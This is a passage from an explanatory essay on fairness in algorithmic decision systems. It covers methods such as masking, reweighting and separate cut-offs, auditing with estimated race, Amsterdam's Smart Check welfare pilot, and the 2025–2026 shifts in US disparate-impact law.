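Kleinberg and colleagues' argument also depends on a label the user can trust. The lender could trust repayment, but the employer with prejudiced managers and the college with prejudiced selectors had no label they could trust. Leaving the trait out was a poor remedy in both cases, but including it would have been worse, because the program would have matched the records better by copying the prejudice more exactly.

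Even with a reliable label, a system that uses a personal trait can make systematic errors. Researchers had fitted the kidney equations to direct measurements of kidney function, about as reliable a label as medicine has, but the version with race still overestimated Black patients' kidney function in later data. A single adjustment for millions of people is crude, and it may not suit patients who differ from those in the original studies.

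Leaving a trait out lowers a group's scores if its recorded risk is higher than its other features suggest, and raises them if its recorded risk is lower. Whether the change is good for the group depends on whether high scores lead to help or harm. The lending row below comes from the audit by Coots and colleagues, described earlier.

| Decision | Group | Effect of omission on the group's predicted risk | What a high risk leads to | Likely result for the group |
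|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job training, Swiss data | Women | Lower | No training | Better |
| Bail or sentencing | Women | Higher | Detention | Worse |
| Monitoring after cancer | Hispanic patients | Lower | More tests | More missed cancers |
| Personal loans | Black borrowers | Lower | Refusal or a higher price | Better |

The result in the first row could easily have been reversed. Austria planned to refuse training to people at the highest risk because it assumed, without testing, that people at medium risk would gain the most from it. If a country gave training to the highest-risk group instead, the same boosted-tree program would select 8.3% of women for it with gender included and 6.1% without, so a developer couldn't tell from the program alone which version was better for women.

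### Impartial compared with whom?

A biased program may still be an improvement if it replaces people who are more biased. Mortgages are useful for comparing programs with people because two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, cover the lender's losses on many American mortgages if the borrower defaults. They charge for this according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, a difference in their interest rates can't be payment for risk.

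Bartlett, Morse and colleagues used this to study discrimination by online algorithmic lenders and traditional lenders. In a 2019 working paper, they found that lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers 0.079 percentage points more interest on home purchase loans than comparable borrowers, or about $240 a year on a $300,000 loan. The gap was 40% smaller at the algorithmic lenders, which also didn't appear to discriminate in approving loans. People still quote the 40% figure as evidence that algorithms are fairer than loan officers.

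The version published in 2022, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, is less encouraging. For loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed, the gap in interest rates was about the same at both kinds of lender. The algorithmic lenders had a smaller gap only on loans with another form of government insurance, and only in some years. The working paper suggests that a program could charge minority borrowers more without knowing their race if it sets higher prices for people who are unlikely to shop around or who live where there is little competition. Many of those people may be Black or Latino.

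Leaving race out of automated mortgage underwriting has not equalised approvals. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo examined the recommendations of automated systems that did not use race, along with lenders' final decisions. The systems approved fewer minority applicants, who had lower credit scores and larger debts on average. Differences in risk also explained most of the gap in lenders' refusals, leaving only 1 or 2 percentage points that human bias might account for. If that is right, taking away loan officers' remaining discretion would do little to equalise approvals, because most of the inequality is already in the credit scores and debts that the automated systems receive.

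The clearest evidence for automation comes from emergency loans to small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. The US government guaranteed the loans, so lenders didn't need to predict who would repay. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found that Black-owned businesses got these loans mostly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their own procedures, they lent more to Black-owned businesses. Automation helped partly by making small loans worthwhile and letting banks reach new areas, but the link with racial hostility suggests that it also removed some human prejudice. This was a much easier test than most, because the programs mainly checked paperwork against fixed rules and had no biased label to learn from.

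Bail is a harder case because someone has to predict what defendants will do. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on past cases from New York City without giving it defendants' race. In simulations, the program could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, and no judge had used the program. Even so, the possible gains are large enough that it would be odd to reject such a program just because it isn't perfectly impartial, since the judges it would advise aren't either.

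## What can be done besides leaving the trait out?

A developer whose records include a trait can do more than use it as an input or delete it. The developer can use the trait while building the program but hide it when the program makes decisions, use it openly by setting a different cut-off for each group, or use it only to check the results. These methods correct different kinds of bias, and some make other kinds worse.

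### Training with the trait, then masking it

In the earlier example of the managers' ratings, deleting sex from the records raised the weight on a year of experience from 1 point to 1.4. The employer could avoid this by deleting sex later:

1. Train the program with sex as an input. It learns to add 1 point for each year of experience and take off 2 for being a woman.
2. When scoring applicants, enter the same value for everybody's sex, such as "man" or the average of the two.
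3. Choose a new cut-off, since the change may have moved everybody's score up or down.

A woman and a man with the same experience now get the same score, and a year of experience is worth 1 point again. The employer needs to know the sex of the people in the old records, but not of new applicants. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a method for removing proxy effects that keeps more accuracy than banning the suspect features.

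Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, illustrate the effect with 100 invented defendants, half of them Black and half white. Of the Black defendants, 80% miss a court date, compared with 20% of the white defendants, and more of the Black defendants have a criminal record. If the program is trained without race, a criminal record adds 70.7 percentage points to a defendant's predicted risk. If it is trained with race, a record adds only 54.1 points, so the other 16.6 came from using the record as a proxy for race. Masking race when the trained program makes its predictions then narrows the gap in average predicted risk from 35 points to 27. When Yang and Dobbie tested this method and a similar one on data from New York City, they found that both would have led to substantially fewer Black defendants being detained than under commonly used programs.

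In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019) call the three steps "train then mask" and choose the cut-off that gives the most accurate decisions. They compared this method with leaving the trait out of a linear program. The gaps are percentage-point differences between groups in the share of people who got a favourable prediction.

| Prediction and trait | Gap, trait left out | Gap, trait masked | Accuracy, left out | Accuracy, masked |
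|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, sex | 16.3 | 9.2 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| Good credit, age | 23 | 19 | 73% | 74% |
| Reoffending, race | 22 | 20 | 76.5% | 76.6% |

The gaps narrowed with almost no loss of accuracy. But the large improvement for income came mostly from men losing favourable predictions. The share of men who received one fell from 24.3% to 18.8%, while the share of women rose only from 8.0% to 9.6%.

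Masking depends on the other features meaning the same thing in every group. In the running example they don't, because a short time in the job was a warning sign only for older borrowers. If the lender trains a program with age and then enters "30 or over" for everybody, it refuses the same 80 good young borrowers as before. If it enters "under 30" for everybody, it lends to all 1,000 people and its profit falls to $5,000.

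Averaging avoids this arbitrary choice. Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, describes a general version, which calculates the score a person would get as a member of each group and blends the scores using fixed weights:

score(*x*) = α<sub>1</sub>*f*(1, *x*) + α<sub>2</sub>*f*(2, *x*)

Here *f*(1, *x*) is the score of a person in group 1 with features *x*. If the average is weighted by each group's share of borrowers, 90% older and 10% younger, people with a short time in their job would score 63%. That is below the lender's break-even point of 80%, so averaging would not help the young borrowers either.

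A more serious objection is that masking removes the trait's effect whether or not that effect was a mistake. In the managers' case, masking removes an effect that came from prejudice in the label. In Stucchio's simulation, the program used race to correct biased entrance tests. Masking race would make predictions for Black students about 0.33 too low, slightly worse than the 0.30 from leaving race out, because it would also stop proxies from making part of the correction. If the groups really do differ, masking also makes the predictions wrong on average for both. This happens in Yang and Dobbie's example, where the masked program predicts a risk of 37% for white defendants and 64% for Black defendants.

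### Adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it

A lender that finds a proxy among its features could also make it less precise. The length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment but reveals age, since nobody aged 25 has a 30-year history. Sharma suggests a lender could cap the recorded length, so that it still separates short histories from moderate ones but no longer identifies the oldest applicants.

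Sharma's "feature adjuster" automates this for any feature that fails the proxy test described earlier:

1. Collect records that include the trait, or an estimate of it.
2. Train a second program to calculate a correction to the proxy for each person, using only the person's other features.
3. Add the corrections to the proxy, and train the main program on the adjusted version.

The second program's training balances two aims. It should reduce the largest share of group members in any region of the feature, *M*, while keeping the corrections δ small. Roughly, it minimises

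*M*² + λ × (average of δ²)

A small λ allows large corrections, which hide the group better but destroy more of the useful information.

In the Californian income data, people of "some other race" made up about 12% of the population but 29% of those with the least education. With a moderate λ, the adjuster cut the 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that deleting education would have lost. Adding random noise to education worked much worse. By the time the noise had cut the share to 20%, keeping education was no more useful than deleting it.

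Like the proxy test, the adjuster does not account for what several features reveal together. It also uses the other features in combination to estimate who belongs to the group, so two applicants who left school at the same age can end up with different adjusted levels of education because they answered other questions differently. If one of them were refused, the lender would struggle to explain this difference to that applicant.

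### Reweighting the records

When the label is at fault, a developer can change how much each record counts in training. Suppose a benefits office has investigated 500 people from group A and 500 from group B, and recorded problems in 300 and 200 of the cases. If the same total had been split equally, each group would have had 250. So each of A's 300 problem cases gets a weight of 250/300, or 0.83, and each of its 200 clean cases gets 250/200, or 1.25. B's problem cases get 1.25 and its clean cases 0.83. In the weighted records the problem rate is 50% in both groups, so group membership alone no longer helps to predict a problem, and proxies for it become much less useful.

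This method takes little effort, works with most kinds of program, and needs the trait only in the old records. But it treats the whole difference between the groups as an error, so the weights overcorrect if part of that difference was real.

Equal rates aren't always the right target, even when everybody agrees that the records are biased. Ghili and colleagues give the example of a college that admits three of four applicants from group A and two of four from group B. Group A's rate is higher because its members have higher test scores. But the college discriminates against them, because when two applicants have identical scores and activities, it admits the one from B and refuses the one from A. Weighting the records to equalise admission rates would lower A's rate and make the discrimination worse.

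### Separate cut-offs

The most direct way to narrow a gap between groups is to use the trait to score everybody as accurately as possible, then set a different cut-off for each group. For example, an employer that wants to hire the same share of female and male applicants could hire the top-scoring tenth of each.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that no rule is more accurate than separate cut-offs for each group at a given pair of acceptance rates. Once the employer has decided how many women and how many men to hire, the most accurate choice is to take the highest-scoring people in each group, as separate cut-offs do. "Accurate" here means accurate about the label, so the proof gives little reassurance if the label is prejudiced.

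The method needs each person's trait at the time of the decision, and it treats people differently because of it. A man may lose a job to a woman with a lower score, and everyone can see why. Ho and Xiang (2020) warn in *Affirmative Algorithms* that the law in the United States may forbid the method.

Some researchers have tried to avoid treating people differently by group by using the trait only in training. They require the program's acceptance rates to be nearly equal across groups, but the finished program never receives the trait. Lipton and colleagues argue that such programs still treat people differently by group, through proxies for the trait, and do so less fairly than separate cut-offs for each group would.

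In a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, past employers had hired on experience alone, and women had 5 years of it on average while men had 11. The records also gave each person's hair length, which had never affected hiring. A hiring program brought the rates for women and men close together by favouring long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, while some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

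Employers would not normally record hair length, so the researchers also used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at an American university. They simulated prejudice by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. A program trained on these records with sex left out admitted women at 71% of the men's rate. The method with hidden sex could raise this to 78% at most, by favouring applicants who resembled women on features such as country and interests, although these only weakly predicted sex (an AUC of 0.59). Five of the 43 applicants who lost a place were women who resembled men. Separate cut-offs were barely better at the same level of accuracy, but they could make the rates almost equal with less than a 1% loss in accuracy.

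This approach also gives developers a reason to collect irrelevant features that reveal the trait, because the program needs them to equalise the rates. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that by changing people's incentives, the approach could worsen the injustice it is meant to reduce. For example, an employer that rewards long hair pressures women to look like a stereotype.

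The criticism applies to Sharma's adjuster to some extent, because its corrections depend on who seems to belong to the group. It applies much less to masking, which stops a feature from standing in for a trait but can't make up for a real difference in the features. If the employer had trained a program on the simulated applicants with sex included and then masked it, the program would have given hair length no weight, since hair length doesn't help predict past hiring once sex and experience are known. But the gap would have remained, because it came from experience.

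### Searching among equally accurate programs

A developer may not need to change any records or cut-offs. As Höltgen and Oliver's experiments showed, programs with nearly the same accuracy can treat groups quite differently, so the developer can look for a better one:

1. Train many programs with different features, settings and random starting points.
2. Discard those that are clearly less accurate than the best.
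3. Measure the gap between groups for each of the rest, and choose the program with the smallest.
4. Measure the chosen program's gap again on new people.

The last step matters because the smallest measured gap is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests 100 programs on 1,000 people from each group, about half of whom get a yes, and that every program's true gap is 10 percentage points. Each measurement would typically be off by about 2 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be about 4 points, although no program was really better than any other. (Similar programs tested on the same people make similar errors, so the effect would be weaker in practice.)

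The search needs the trait only for testing, and the developer gives up little accuracy. But there may be no good alternative. If a group's recorded repayment rate really is lower, a program with a much smaller gap will usually be less accurate. Sharma notes that some people argue lenders need not adopt an alternative that fails to meet their business objective.

Developers also have to decide whether to minimise the strength of the proxies or the size of the gap. Fagan would choose the program with the weakest proxies, which may not be the one with the smallest gap. The lender's question about time in the job, for instance, was a weak proxy for age but caused a large gap.

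### Auditing for a trait the system never received

An auditor who wants to compare approval rates for Black and white applicants has to know each applicant's race. If an organisation removes race from all its records, and not only from the program's inputs, the auditor can't make this comparison. Some organisations don't make such comparisons anyway. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare fraud program singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own program for bias.

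American lenders often estimate race by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to a racial group, then adjusts that share using the applicant's address. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname belong to the group, which is odds of 3 to 7. If members of the group are four times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 12 to 7, or a probability of 63%. The auditor then counts the applicant as 0.63 of a member. This calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

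Estimates like these usually make a gap look smaller. In an example of Sharma's, an estimator gives every real member of a group a 0.9 probability of membership and everyone else 0.1. If the two groups are the same size and a lender approves 50% of members and 70% of other people, the auditor would calculate an approval rate of 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52% for the group and 68% for the rest, so a gap of 20 points would look like 16. An auditor can correct for this after measuring the estimator's errors on people whose race is known, but only if the errors are unrelated to who gets approved.

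They often will have something to do with it. The method is more likely to miss members of a minority who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and these people may be richer or poorer than other members. An invented example shows how a lender could then equalise approvals for the estimated groups and still have a large gap between the real ones:

| Estimated group | Real members of A | Approved | Real members of B | Approved | Overall approval rate |
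|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 52 | 40 | 13 | 50% |
| B | 10 | 8 | 60 | 27 | 50% |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 50% |

An auditor who used the estimates would find no gap at all, yet the lender approved 60% of A and 40% of B.

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues report in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (May 2026) that this problem is general. They consider programs that should give two groups the same spread of predictions without receiving the trait. They find that guessing each person's group and applying the correction for that group generally fails to make predictions fair for the real groups. In their illustration, most of the original gap remains. Their method instead adjusts each prediction according to how strongly the person's features point to one group or the other, and it brings the two groups' predictions much closer together. They build on a proof that the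 most accurate program that gives both groups the same spread of predictions without seeing the trait works by implicitly inferring it. This supports Lipton and colleagues' argument that hiding the trait from such a program doesn't stop it from treating people differently by group.

### Why no program can pass every audit

An auditor who knows everybody's trait still has to choose what to compare. One side in the COMPAS dispute relied on equal error rates, and the other on *calibration*, which means that a score indicates the same risk in every group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that risk scores can't meet both standards when the groups' base rates differ, unless the predictions are perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version of this result for yes-or-no predictions.

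The argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that a program flags benefit applications for investigation. Let *p* be the share of a group's applications that contain a problem, *t* the share of those problems that the program catches, and *v* the share of its flags that are correct. Out of all the group's applications, the program correctly flags a share *pt*. For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, and all of the wrong ones fall on the share 1 − *p* of applications that have no problem. The chance that a problem-free application gets flagged is therefore

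*pt*(1 − *v*) / (*v*(1 − *p*))

Calibration requires *v* to be the same for both groups, and equal error rates require *t* to be the same. If *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless the program never flags anybody wrongly. In this example, *t* is 60% and *v* is 75% in both groups:

| Group | Applications | With a problem | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance of a wrong flag if there is no problem |
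|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 of 50, or 20% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 of 80, or 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the program misses the same share of problems in both. But an applicant from A who has done nothing wrong is four times as likely to be investigated as one from the other group.

Under the theorem, the gaps can't all be zero. People sometimes take this to mean that narrowing one gap always widens another, and Lighthouse Reports goes too far by making a similar claim about fraud detection. A more accurate program can narrow several gaps at once, and a program that made no mistakes would have no gap in error rates or in what a flag means. The trade-off is unavoidable only once accuracy has stopped improving.

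### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these remedies on a real system. When somebody applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether the application needs an investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a program, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the real problems.

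Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw unusual access to its Smart Check program and test results. Their account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They dropped age after consulting a council of welfare recipients and advocates, which still came to oppose the whole project. The program was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, with city employees' judgements as the labels. The city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective.

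In 2022 the city ran the program on recent applications and had experts check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before adopting a program. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

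How unfair the program looked depended on the measure. These are Lighthouse's figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

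By the second measure, the program was harder on Dutch applicants, because a larger share of its flags against them were mistaken. By every other measure, it was harder on non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the third measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The city can calculate this share by checking only the people it flags, but equalizing it doesn't protect innocent applicants equally. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others were worth investigating. If the program had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have passed the city's test, but an applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 26% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 35% chance if not.

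To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training records. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for the other cases. On the city's chosen measure, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. But the difference between the groups in how often a flag was mistaken grew, and so did the program's bias against full-time parents, which the city had not tested for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes.

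The city then used the program on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that should be flagged. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others.

The program flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary cases. A higher cut-off would have fixed that. Nobody has explained the reversal, but some of it may be chance, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for this purpose. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the program wrongly flagged 15% of the men, then a rate 22% higher for women is a difference of 3.3 percentage points, with a standard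 error of about 1.9. Chance alone could fairly easily produce that. The same uncertainty would have made it hard for the city to show that a corrected program was fair.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the program wasn't discriminating. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists September 2023 as the end of the program's use. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify such a biased program. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

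Stopping the program was reasonable, because it was unfair and had also failed at its main job, reducing investigations. But stopping it returned the decision to the caseworkers, and the city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals without correcting it. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

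## Does the law ask only that a trait be left out, or also that unequal results be justified?

Amsterdam's officials chose to stop Smart Check. A court can make an organisation justify unequal results only if the law lets somebody bring a claim over them, which depends on the country, the kind of decision and the trait. American law has two theories of discrimination. Under *disparate treatment*, a claimant must prove that the organisation treated people differently because of a protected trait. Under *disparate impact*, the claimant must prove that a neutral-looking practice burdens one group more than others. The organisation then loses if it lacks a sufficient justification, regardless of its intent.

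### One hiring rule under two theories

Suppose a delivery company trains a program on the records of its past staff, with sex left out. The program learns that people with a gap of a year or more in their work history tend to leave sooner, so it rejects every applicant who has one. Of the 500 men and 500 women who apply, 400 men and 250 women pass, because more of the women took time off to raise children.

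A rejected woman who sues for disparate treatment has to prove why the company rejected her. She would win if a manager had told the developers to mark women down. She would also win if a manager had chosen the gap rule to keep mothers out, even though the program never received anybody's sex. But if the program found the rule by itself and nobody at the company wanted fewer women, she would probably lose. Disparate treatment law therefore comes close to requiring only omission, since the company has to keep sex out of the decision and not bring it back on purpose.

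The same theory limits what the company can do about the gap. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. That probably rules out a lower cut-off for women on a scoring program.

Disparate impact works differently. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, sets out the legal test in a guide for workers. Applied to the delivery company, it has three steps:

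1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the unequal results. Here 50% of women and 80% of men pass. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate usually counts as evidence, and the women's rate is five-eighths of the men's.
2. The company shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It could try to prove that gaps really do predict who leaves, and that early departures are costly.
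3. If the company succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would meet its needs with less harm, and that the company refuses to adopt it. Suppose that a short work test predicts who will stay just as well, and that 330 men and 320 women pass it. The company would interview the same number of people, and the gap would nearly vanish.

The applicant doesn't have to prove anybody's motives at any step.

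The Supreme Court established this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required workers to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test, although neither had much to do with job performance. The Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Neither requirement used race, so leaving race out would have changed nothing. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions do not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for a minority.

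In 1989 the Court made disparate impact claims harder to win. It held in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* that workers must identify the specific practice that causes a disparity, and that they, not the employer, bear the final burden of proof on whether the practice is justified. Congress reversed the second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII for the first time. The Act lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis, as is true of many learned programs. Otherwise, the need to identify a specific practice could defeat a claim about a program with thousands of features.

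### The 2026 credit rule

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 so that lenders would make credit available "with fairness, impartiality, and without discrimination" based on sex or marital status, and added race, age and other traits in 1976. Congress did not specify which standard of impartiality it meant. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the first regulations, decided that lenders could be liable for unjustified unequal results as well as for intentional discrimination. It called this rule the "effects test", which stayed in the regulations for almost fifty years.

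The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes those regulations, removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The final rule appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. Under the new official commentary, the Act prohibits neutral criteria only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected trait.

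The bureau relies mainly on the wording of the credit law, which simply forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed traits. The laws on jobs and housing contain phrases about consequences, such as a ban on practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. Opponents replied that a Senate report on the 1976 amendments described courts and agencies as "free to look at the effects" of a lender's practices. They added that the credit law treats intent as one factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau answered that a committee report can't override the text, and that the provision on damages may refer only to degrees of intent. The text somewhat favours the bureau, but the history is unusually direct evidence of what Congress expected in 1976.

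The rule matters most for proxies that a program finds by itself. In the earlier example, a lender's program refused 80 good young borrowers because of a question about time in the job. Under the old commentary, a rejected 24-year-old could have argued that the lender had a less harmful way to meet its business needs. One such way might have been to include age, which the Act lets lenders consider in a statistically sound scoring system as long as they don't count it against applicants of 62 or over. Under the new commentary, the applicant has no claim, because nobody designed the question to exclude young people and nobody at the lender knew that it did.

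This makes the legality of a decision depend on how the lender arrived at it. A lender that awards points by postal code to avoid Black customers still breaks the law. But on the bureau's reading, a lender may legally use a program that learns the same points from repayment records, even though it refuses credit to the same people.

The answer is less clear once the lender finds out. If an audit reveals the problem with the job question and the lender keeps the question because it is profitable, the lender probably has not "applied" a proxy with the intention of disadvantaging the young, since it is acting in spite of the harm to them. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of them men, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.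 Judges often borrow that definition for other discrimination claims.

The lender's position would be weaker if it had also found an equally profitable program that did not exclude the young, because rejecting that program would suggest that the lender wanted to exclude them. Höltgen and Oliver found that programs with nearly equal accuracy can treat groups quite differently, so such alternatives may be fairly common. But a lender has to search to find them, and the rule gives it less reason to do so. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check for disparities. The bureau declined to add any guidance, saying the question was too detailed for a regulation.

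On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. The suit challenges three changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. The rule ends the effects test, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Odette Williamson of the Center argues that credit discrimination persists, "sometimes in new and disguised ways", now that financial products use AI.

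### The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission

The credit rule is part of a wider federal policy. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had been interpreting it unconstitutionally.

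The office did not reject disparate impact altogether. It argued that unequal results should matter only as a way to uncover probable intent, and it tightened all three steps of the test:

- The applicant must prove that the practice itself, and not some outside cause, produced the disparity.
- The employer needs only a rational business reason. The office presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job.
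- The applicant must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, counting its cost and other burdens. If the employer can reasonably dispute that, the applicant loses.

The delivery company could defend its program much more easily under this version. It would no longer need a careful study of whether gaps predict departures, because a plausible connection would be enough. If the work test cost $20 a person, testing 1,000 applicants would cost $20,000, and the company could reject the test for that reason and keep using a program that rejects half of the women.

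*Griggs* fits this reading only partly. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it imposed a new test on the day Title VII took effect, so there was good reason to suspect its motives. But the Court accepted the finding that the company had not intended to discriminate, and still ruled against it. It wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

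The strict requirement for alternatives is also open to challenge. The office cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective and no more costly, but the 1991 Act defines an alternative practice by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided that case. Although the cited passage quotes an opinion from 1988, only four justices had joined that part of the opinion.

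Three days later the office issued a second opinion, which concluded that the credit law covers only intentional discrimination. On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and shares responsibility for the credit law, announced that it would stop bringing any disparate-impact claims. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the commission promised to keep pursuing lenders that hide discriminatory intent behind neutral policies. It also ruled out using its general power over "unfair" business practices against discrimination, as a majority of the commissioners had done in earlier settlements with car dealers.

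### Does liability for results push firms to use the trait?

Critics of disparate impact argue that it defeats its own purpose, because an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has to keep track of race and sex, and its safest course is to adjust its decisions until the groups' results are equal. The FTC maintains that almost any policy affects groups differently, so anyone could face a claim. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who had promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anybody who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and had not had to pay.

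*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the best-known example of such pressure. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than the others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The case shows that the pressure is real, but also that an employer can already be held liable for giving in to it too readily.

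Research on programs supports part of the critics' argument. A program that must accept men and women at equal rates without being given their sex can end up favouring applicants who resemble women, as with the long-haired applicants in Lipton and colleagues' simulation. But disparate-impact law doesn't require equal rates, and an employer can keep a rule that produces a large gap if the rule is well-founded and there is no better alternative. Heriot's challenge concerns only the first step of the test, and an employer can still win at the second. The FTC replies that the business-necessity defence gives little protection in practice, but it cites mostly legal commentators rather than data on how often employers lose.

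The danger is also smaller in lending than in hiring. Opponents of the credit rule pointed out that a lender can approve one applicant without refusing another, whereas a promotion can go to only one firefighter. They also objected that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders using protected traits out of fear of liability.

Supporters of disparate impact argue that intent is too hard to prove, especially when a program makes the decision. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, from an American advocacy group, calls the theory a key tool against policies that look neutral but have discriminatory effects. The FTC answers that judges have decades of experience in seeing through false excuses. That experience helps when a manager lies about why he chose a rule, but it helps much less when no manager chose the rule, because nobody has to make an excuse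 for it. The CFPB accepted that some unequal results will now go without a remedy under the credit law, and called this Congress's choice. It added that liability for results could burden AI developers and so discourage models that would extend credit to more people.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. By that standard, an employer that tests a hundred equally accurate programs and picks the one with the smallest racial gap might be discriminating intentionally. Yet the office also treats an employer's refusal of an equally effective, less harmful alternative as grounds for suspecting intentional discrimination. An employer that knows the racial gaps of two equally good programs could therefore arouse suspicion whichever one it chooses, so it may be safest not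 to measure the gaps at all.

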